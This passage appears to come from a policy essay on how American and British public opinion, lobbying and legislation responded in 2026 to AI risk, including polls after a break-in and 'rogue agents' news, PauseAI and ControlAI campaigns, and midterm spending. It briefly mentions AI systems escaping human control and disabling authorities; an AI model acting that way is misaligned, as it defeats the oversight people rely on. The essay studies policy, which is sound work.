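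A good comparison between two polls shows almost no change in opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, had already found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The autumn edition, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put that share at 53% and called it little changed since March. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs and schools, which a hacking incident doesn't affect much.

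In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question was first asked in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone would produce a 3-point gap more than one time in ten. The August poll also came after the break-in, so the rise is better evidence about events later in the summer than about the break-in.

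The poll question closest to catastrophic risk is how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In November 2023, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The wording is ambiguous, since people can be concerned about a terrible outcome they consider very unlikely, but the ambiguity was present in both years.

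The 19-point rise among liberals is large, but those polls were three years apart, and some of the increase came early. In 2025, YouGov reported that concern about human extinction was higher than in March of that year. Other worries were growing too. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the last week of June 2026, a share that had risen over several years.

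To attribute a change in opinion to an event, researchers therefore need at least two earlier polls, which show where opinion was already going. Suppose concern stood at 45% in March, 48% in June and 53% in September, and the event happened in July. Concern was rising by a point a month before the event, and at that rate it would have reached 51% by September. The event can therefore have added only about 2 points, not the 5 suggested by comparing June with September alone.

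### Did the event matter, or what people had already heard?

On one view, the break-in did in a few weeks what years of warnings had not. In a conversation The Argument published before the break-in, Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. His colleague Lakshya Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how badly Republicans would suffer became clear only after it happened.

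The other view is that warnings had taught people what such an event meant. Someone who has heard for years that AI might escape human control will see the break-in as an early example of that, while someone who has never heard of the alignment problem could take it as a story about poor computer security. At the November march in London, a protester called Chris told a reporter that cyber security was important but separate from the "extra risk" of the most dangerous systems.

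The polls don't support the strong form of the first view. Concern was already rising before July, and the poll questions repeated afterwards either showed little change or can't show how much of it happened over the summer. The sharpest change was among liberals, although conservatives had access to the same news. That suggests people's existing political loyalties, perhaps including their feelings about a president who backs fast AI development, influenced how they interpreted it. By mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

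The second view has problems too. After a summer of news about rogue agents, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were still more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. If earlier messages had taught the public how to interpret the break-in, most people hadn't drawn the conclusion campaigners intended.

The break-in's effect on opinion is harder to separate from that of warnings about AI because new warnings followed it. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying AI could wipe out humanity, and a colleague who remained at the company estimated the chance of this at above 10% within a decade. The heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, and 69% of people in the Reuters poll said they had followed that news. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, credits both the break-in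 and the researchers who spoke up afterwards with suddenly making the danger a subject of public debate. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its polling to a week of warnings. The September figures therefore probably reflect both the break-in and what prominent people said about it. The executives might not have spoken without the break-in, and their statements may be why the public paid attention to it.

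Differences between countries provide further, though weak, evidence. The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе* describes a survey by Gallup and Microsoft in 37 countries, in which negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. It also reports that the news site 404 Media suggested Americans are more pessimistic because AI developers keep telling them the technology might kill everyone. That suggestion does not obviously fit Egypt or Palestine, which are not centres of AI safety campaigning, and Gallup's researcher said nobody could yet explain the pattern.

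Repeating the questions from Pew's latest global survey would allow a better test. The survey covered more than 42,000 people in 37 countries between February and May 2026, according to 444, so it recorded opinion just before the break-in. With a second round of answers, researchers could compare countries where the press had often discussed extinction with countries where it rarely had. If concern rose equally in both, the event probably mattered on its own. A larger rise where the warnings were familiar would support the view that the earlier messaging contributed.

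### Does the organisation have to exist first?

PauseAI's case for funding depends on the claim that a movement must build its capacity before the event, because the opportunity to change policy will be brief. Both historical cases support the need for existing capacity. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had staff, members and boats long before the GM soya arrived, and the freeze campaign drew on churches and older peace groups. But most of these organisations existed for other purposes and took up the new cause when it became promising. An environmental group or trade union could likewise take up AI after a disaster, with far more members than PauseAI.

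Birkland's study of disasters is better evidence, because it compares similar events that differed in who was ready to respond. A community of scientists and engineers wanted stronger buildings and used each earthquake to argue for them. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and the discussion after them dealt more with relief for the victims. Preparation seems to have affected what politicians talked about. But the scientists and engineers were experts with a technical proposal, so they seem more like MIRI's treaty team than a mass movement.

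Residents near Three Mile Island are a partial counterexample. Some of their groups formed only after the accident, but these groups and their allies helped delay the restart of the undamaged reactor until 1985.

The second half of PauseAI's claim looks doubtful. More than three years passed between the BSE announcement and the moratorium on GM crops, and the freeze campaign had about as long between Forsberg's proposal and the vote in the House. Even the oil spill law took 17 months. An organisation could have recruited and trained many people in that time. AI may develop too fast for three years to be much use, but these earlier campaigns are not evidence of that.

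The break-in of July 2026 was an early test for PauseAI, only weeks after da Rui and Fournes published their essay. At the time, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than the federation could take in, and its money was due to run out in October. Its London march in November again drew a crowd reported in the hundreds, while a separate group's San Francisco march was smaller than the one in July. These results are disappointing for anyone who expected the break-in to bring in many more marchers. PauseAI could answer that the event was too small or that the group had too little money to respond. Both may be true, but the claim that the group needed more capacity can't be tested if every weak response counts as proof of it.

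A fairer test would use places where PauseAI is strong. Its French chapter had more than 100 paying members and had started ten local groups since December. If preparation matters, letters to legislators should have increased more after July in French towns with a local group than in similar towns without one. Groups tend to form where people already care, so the comparison would need to measure the growth in letters, not just the total.

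Organisation also cannot supply a missing stream. After July, the problem with AI was visible and several proposals were ready, including MIRI's draft treaty. But Trump favoured rapid development, and the House was in recess until November, which The Straits Times said left little chance of quick action.

### The campaigns nobody writes about

Anyone looking for lessons tends to pick campaigns that won, or at least became famous. Almost all of them turn out to have had a dramatic event, which makes events look essential. Two invented histories of 100 campaigns show why this doesn't follow:

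| | Campaigns with an event | Of these, won | Campaigns without an event | Of these, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 40 | 8 (20%) | 60 | 2 (3%) |
| Second history | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |

In both histories ten campaigns won, and eight of the ten had an event, so someone who studied only the winners couldn't tell the two histories apart. But an event made a campaign six times as likely to win in the first history and made no difference in the second. The histories differ only in the campaigns that lost, and few people write books about those campaigns.

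Hindsight adds to the problem, because historians are more likely to describe an incident as a turning point if a law followed it. Birkland partly avoided this bias by starting from lists of disasters, including many that led to no change in policy.

Campaigns can fail even after a shocking event. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. A bill to extend background checks on gun buyers reached the Senate in April 2013. Around nine in ten Americans supported such checks, but the bill won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

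The campaign against GM food also had an American branch, in which some of the same organisations opposed the same companies. It had its own event in 2000, when a GM maize approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. Yet two years later Oregon voters rejected, by about 70% to 30%, a proposal that would only have required GM food to be labelled.

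## When does public support become law?

The background check bill failed after Sandy Hook despite overwhelming public support. Political scientists have tried to measure how unusual such failures are. They use the term "policy responsiveness" for the degree to which laws follow changes in public opinion. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether unease about AI can lead to laws, although a national swing between the parties makes the result hard to interpret.

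### How often majorities get their way

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips of Columbia University estimated how many people in each American state supported 39 policies, on subjects such as abortion, health care, education and policing. They found that states were much more likely to have a policy if more of their residents wanted it. But a state's policy matched the majority view only about half the time.

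An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 55% of people support a policy in each of ten states, and 75% support it in each of ten others. Two of the first ten states have adopted it, and eight of the second ten have. Adoption follows opinion closely, yet 10 of the 20 states haven't adopted a policy that most of their people support.

Lax and Phillips found that policies matched majority opinion more often when they were more salient, which they judged by press coverage. AI was salient by that measure in 2026, when newspapers wrote about it constantly, but almost nobody named it when Gallup asked an open question about the country's main problem. Legislators deciding whether they can safely ignore voters probably care more about what voters name as the main problem than about press coverage.

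Comparing states can't show that legislators were reacting to opinion, because people with similar views also tend to elect similar politicians. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested directly whether legislators respond to opinion in a 2008 experiment in New Mexico, when the legislature met to decide what to do with a budget surplus. They polled voters in every district and sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 state House members the results for their own districts. The members who received the results then voted more in line with opinion in their districts than the others did.

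The experiment is good evidence that some legislators will follow public opinion once they know what it is. But those legislators were deciding how to use spare money, which is easier than regulating a rich industry. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) had less success when they offered 2,346 American legislators a website showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. A campaign that commissions district polls on AI therefore also has to get legislators to read them, ideally just before a vote.

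### Whose opinion counts

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes in American national policy between 1981 and 2002. For each one they compared the opinions of people with average incomes, the opinions of people richer than 90% of Americans, and the positions of powerful interest groups. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

Gilens and Page found that affluent people and organised groups had a considerable effect on whether a policy was adopted. After controlling for both, they found that the opinions of average citizens had almost no effect. Policy change was also difficult in general. Even when 80% of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

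*When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), the main rebuttal, by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, reexamined the same 1,779 proposals. Majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of them. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page can reply that winning isn't the same as having influence, because average citizens may get what they want only when richer people happen to want it too. The argument is hard to settle because the two groups disagree so rarely.

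The groups also don't seem far apart on AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomly combined features. A proposal might aim at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and apply nationally or internationally. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Respondents with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs also preferred safety, though less strongly, and they supported government control more than others did.

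Of the approaches that Lundgren and Tallberg compared, American policy was furthest from what people wanted, including what Americans wanted. Disagreement between rich and average citizens doesn't explain this gap well. The influence of organised interests is a more likely explanation, because AI companies closely follow bills that most voters will never hear about. The public's preference is also modest, since more than two in five choices in the survey still went to innovation when people had to pick.

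### Two AI lobbies in the midterms

Two networks of political committees tried to influence who would write the rules. Leading the Future wanted light national regulation that would override state laws, and its donors included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules and had money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others. NDTV Profit reports these results:

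| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future appears to have done much better, but many of its candidates had safe seats. Suppose 40 of the 48 ran where their party wins 97% of the time, and the other 8 had even chances. With no help from anyone, the average number of winners would be

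40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8

In this invented case, the 41 victories would not be evidence of influence. A group that backs only outsiders in close races could have a much lower win rate and still change more results.

The real spending does look cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal records a few days before the election and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where each party picks its candidates.

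The national swing makes the results even harder to interpret. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. A Democrat who promised to regulate AI may have won because of that promise, or because 2026 was a good year for Democrats. Separating the two would require comparing Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats in similar districts who didn't. If, for example, the first group gained 7 points on the previous election and the second gained 6, AI could account for at most about one point of the gain, and perhaps for none of it if stronger candidates were more likely to raise the subject.

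Voters often didn't know that AI was the reason for the spending. Curi (2026) notes in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' advertisements largely avoided AI. An advertisement about crime or prices may help a candidate win, but the victory doesn't show what voters think of AI.

AI money was most visible in the June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation.

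Two other politicians who wrote or sponsored state AI laws won seats in Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's, won a district that a Republican had taken by less than a point in 2024, so the national swing could easily have been enough to elect him. Both men will be useful to campaigners in Congress, whatever the reason they won.

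The result in South Carolina is more surprising because the state is heavily Republican. Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". This suggests that opposing data centres didn't hurt Andrews, but one upset in a landslide year can't show how much it helped her.

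The money may have been aimed mainly at politicians who weren't in those races. Leading the Future copied a crypto industry committee that had punished a few critics so that others would keep quiet. A single expensive defeat could frighten many legislators, and win rates wouldn't capture that effect. But the threat seems to have backfired. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, but he still came out in favor of state AI regulation.

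Votes and amendments in the new Congress will be better evidence of influence than the election results. If members who received help from Leading the Future weaken AI bills more often than similar members who didn't, its spending probably influenced them. The comparison would have to account for the views those members held before the advertising began.

### What campaigners asked for and what they got

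Some winning candidates share PauseAI's goals. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, supports a ban on superintelligence. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, built his campaign on opposition to data centres and called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A bill along these lines already exists. In September, Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters saw it as a top priority for Congress and for Democrats running for president.

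The bill's limit is a little looser than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The laws that have actually passed are far milder:

| Measure | What it would do or does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbids training above 10²⁴ operations | No government has adopted it |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill | Halts training above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review system exists; bans superintelligence | In committee |
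| FRONTIER Act | Sets rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for developers training above 10²⁶ operations | Its co-author is rewriting it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary |
| Local data-centre measures | Size limits, temporary halts and some bans | Voters approved about 40 |

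Landes describes the Sanders and Casar bill in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* and reports that offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

A demand can be weakened before it becomes law, as happened in New York. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final version relies on companies publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. SB 315 in Illinois and SB 813 in California deal with independent audits, which make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety plan. The heads of six technology companies also accepted outside auditors in the White House accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026, but the Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to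 police themselves.

None of these state laws or promises limits how powerful a model can be. Even if an auditor found that a company had tested its new model as planned and that the results were alarming, the company could still train a bigger one. The laws may slow development slightly if staff spend longer on tests or executives delay a release they would have to explain. The best argument for campaigners to support the laws is that they create things a stricter law would need, such as trained auditors, a legal definition of a powerful model and an official record of incidents.

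The opposite worry is that a weak law will satisfy people. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat that calls for less heat as a room warms up. In his model

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they demand. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on government spending, most clearly on defence. When spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise again.

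Suppose the strictness of AI law runs from 0 to 10. The law is now at 2, the public wants 7, and a pause would be at 9. Demand for stricter law is the difference between what the public wants and the current law, which is 5. If legislators require audits and bring the law up to 5, demand falls to 2, although a pause is still 4 points away. Another incident could raise what the public wants to 9, and demand would return to 4.

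This mechanism works only if people notice the new law. Most Americans see some news about defence spending, but few could describe the RAISE Act, so the act probably won't reduce demand much. A signing ceremony at the White House is more likely to reassure people, though it does less to restrain companies. AI also keeps changing, so a law strict enough for the models of 2026 may look too weak for those of 2028. Demand would then rise again even if the law stayed in place.

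### Forty votes against data centres

The ballot measures on data centres came closest to turning opinion directly into rules. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 local measures in ten states and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. NDTV Profit refers to 43 cities, while Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45 measures, some of which did not yet have results. Twenty of those 45 were in Ohio, where Urbana and Hubbard each passed an outright ban with more than three quarters of the vote.

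These voters were answering a specific question about their own town, and they didn't have to wait for a legislature to respond. Conditions for turning public opinion into law are unlikely to be better. But few of them were voting out of concern about catastrophic risk, judging by the reasons opponents of data centres had given pollsters.

Many of the limits are also narrow. Some apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Owners of existing data centres may profit, because they face less competition from new ones.

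Earlier local bans hardly slowed construction. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. That was about 6% of the 38 gigawatts companies expected to open by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic were also looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fall below a 25-megawatt limit.

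It's too early to know what effect the November votes will have. Refusals to allow data centres could matter more if they spread from towns to states, since a halt on permits in Texas would affect far more projects than a ban in Urbana. Even then, a company short of computing power could keep training its next model by serving fewer customers. A shortage of data centres would probably raise the price of using AI before it stopped anyone from building a more dangerous system.

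### Sixty senators and one president

A national limit on training would apply to every company in the country, but it is much harder to pass than a town ordinance. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. With 56 Democrats, a bill would need at least four Republican votes, plus one more for each Democrat who refuses.

The president then has to sign the bill. After the election, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. If everyone votes, that takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republicans in Congress face less pressure from their voters to join than Democrats do from theirs. In the exit poll, 39% of Republican voters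 called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 65% of Democrats.

Senate rules favour opponents of new laws. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation couldn't pass the Senate without 60 votes. His side can stop a bill with only 41 senators, or weaken it with a few allies who will trade their support for softer wording. Voters who care only a little about AI are unlikely to punish a senator for a compromise in a subclause.

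Congress can make AI rules harder to veto by attaching them to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, because a veto would also hold up money for the armed forces. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, proposals with support in both parties, such as export controls on chips and online protection for children, have the best chance. An AI pause doesn't have that support, and Democrats disagree about what to do about the most powerful models. Some want a federal agency to set safety standards, while others would require AI companies to get a charter, as banks do.

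### The fight over state laws

While Congress hesitates, states can pass their own laws, but a federal law can override them, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling that states may not exceed or a floor that they may build on. This difference could matter more to campaigners than anything else in a federal bill, because a weak ceiling would cancel stronger laws in New York or Illinois.

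The difficulty of passing laws has helped the campaigners here. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition to the order from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

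In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill that would have required the largest developers to hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

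Supporters of a national rule argue that a company can't easily follow fifty different ones. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said states might define the same products differently and that the costs would fall hardest on small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered on the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's complaint is reasonable for consumer products, but it has less force for laws that apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because no small firm trains models of that size.

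Fiefia had reason to be wary of Washington. His own bill, which would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, passed a Utah House committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the bill evidently didn't ruin his standing with his party's voters.

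Colorado yielded to pressure to change its AI law even though no federal statute required it to. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and the legislature rewrote it before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". When campaigners celebrated the victories of two state lawmakers in November, the legislature had already weakened this law, which was the best-known work of one of them.

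### What Congress has done since the election

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI. Three days after the midterms, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats were preparing many bills on AI and data centres. The new members don't take office until January, so whether the midterms lead to legislation won't be clear until 2027.

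More than two dozen House members from both parties have already formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to draft bills and help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes how Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the successor to the June draft. Her new outline would make federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed. It would also require companies to disclose when they use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement, and to submit that work to audits.

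Those changes suggest that the election gave the Democrats more bargaining power. They may also make the bill harder to pass. Obernolte hadn't agreed to them by the end of November, and the bill has little chance of reaching 60 votes in the Senate without Republican support.

On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on federal permits. Among other things, the bill would direct regulators to protect household electricity customers from the costs of data centres. This is quick progress on voters' clearest complaint, but the bill would not limit the training of powerful models.

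Policy moved fastest on the export of AI chips to China. House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

This is a focusing event of the kind Birkland described, and draft laws were ready when it happened, but marches about extinction played no part in it. Export controls mainly slow China, and could even speed up American companies by leaving more chips for them to buy. One result is that Nvidia said it would make some foreign cloud companies verify where its chips are. That may still help anyone who wants a treaty, because inspectors would need this information to enforce a limit on training.

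### Why a treaty is harder still

A US treaty needs the president to negotiate it and two thirds of the senators present to approve it. If all 100 voted, 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. The president could sign an executive agreement instead, but a successor could abandon it just as easily.

Public support alone doesn't get a treaty ratified. Around eight in ten Americans supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but few cared enough about it to vote a senator out, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

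Public support for international rules on AI is weakest in the United States and China, where a treaty would need it most. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Respondents weren't asked about a particular treaty, so these results don't show that either public would reject one. But American campaigners can't assume that voters who want strict rules at home also want to negotiate them with Beijing. Even if campaigners fully persuaded American voters, someone would still have to persuade China's government, which doesn't face competitive elections.

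### Europe without the veto

The European Union has already done part of what American campaigners are asking for. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Those duties generally begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The AI Act sets no upper limit on training, so it would not satisfy PauseAI either, but Lundgren and Tallberg judge the EU's approach the closest to what the public wants.

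Mass pressure about superintelligence had little to do with the EU's AI Act. Officials had decided that AI needed a law before most voters had an opinion about it. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later.

Britain is harder to explain for campaigners who blame the American system. Its public is among the most supportive in the seven countries of putting safety ahead of innovation. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, then won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. With a majority that size, the government faced no equivalent of a presidential veto or the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but by the autumn of 2026 it had not introduced a bill to keep the promise. Too few voters were likely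 to punish ministers for waiting.

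## Can campaigners persuade legislators and companies without a mass movement?

The best argument for lobbying legislators directly is that they can pass a law without waiting for voters to demand one. A British government with a large majority could do this for superintelligence, and the EU's AI Act showed that mass opinion doesn't have to shift first. Campaigners can meet legislators one at a time, explain the whole argument and answer objections.

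### Briefing Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tested this approach in Britain since late 2024. Its staff brief politicians and ask them to sign a statement that cites experts' warnings about extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, one of the briefers recalls being told early on by MPs and their staff that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

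By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did the work, in more than 160 meetings. According to the latest figures on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and has over 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters.

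Among politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% signed. If all 160 meetings were with such politicians, they produced about 78 signatures, and the other 47 or so people signed without a meeting. Nearly half is a high rate, though politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation. Even if ControlAI met all 650 MPs and persuaded them at the same rate, it would win over 315, 11 short of a majority.

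lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain, including these three:

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | Briefings |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | about 12 months | Public pressure, local referendums |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | about 5.5 years | Pressure from constituents |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | Mass letter-writing, coalition |

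The analysis ranks ControlAI among the fastest and most efficient of these campaigns. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded. They disclose this, but they also chose which campaigns to compare. The Big Ask collected names faster, at about 118 a year against ControlAI's 94, although these were only signatures on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to little. The Big Ask also ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, after some 200,000 people had written to their MPs.

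An election can also remove legislators who have signed on to a campaign. A network of Conservative MPs interested in the environment had more than 130 members at its peak and 49 after the party's defeat in 2024.

### What the signatures led to

Two debates in the House of Lords followed the briefings. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, tabled an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, compared with the roughly 46 who had signed the statement by May. The government has since rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

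Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by getting round or disabling the authorities. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government declined. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and almost never against the government's wishes. On 19 November the Welsh MP Ben Lake led a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber.

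ControlAI got a little-known subject onto Parliament's agenda within two years, but this has not yet led to a law. Part of the reason may be that it meets ordinary MPs, who can raise a subject, but rarely ministers, who control most of what becomes law. By lgonza's count, the industry had at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and ControlAI had about one.

The signers also want different things. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Fortune that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as guardrails and official recognition of the threat (Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A government could make that investment without acting on superintelligence.

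### Who persuaded the prime minister?

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had just sent him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had gained prominence since he took office in July. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he admitted he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the Cabinet, and that he credited that minister with raising everyone's understanding.

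This is good evidence that a leader can change position without a mass movement. But he credited a minister and government experts. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, before Burnham arrived. It also helped that a cyberattack, which investigators thought AI had enabled, had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

His new position is still very different from ControlAI's. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants the G20 countries to agree on in 2027: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks, and benefit to the public. None of them limits how powerful a model may be.

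A committee of MPs has come closer to what campaigners want. It called for a regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It had heard former AI company employees describe the commercial pressures and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns. Ministers can ignore the recommendation, but it gives campaigners a specific proposal with the authority of Parliament rather than of a pressure group.

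### A memo to every MP

PauseAI UK also lobbies. Before a December 2025 debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, the group sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. It said this had put it in a strong position to work with those MPs on amendments, though a reader asked how it knew that.

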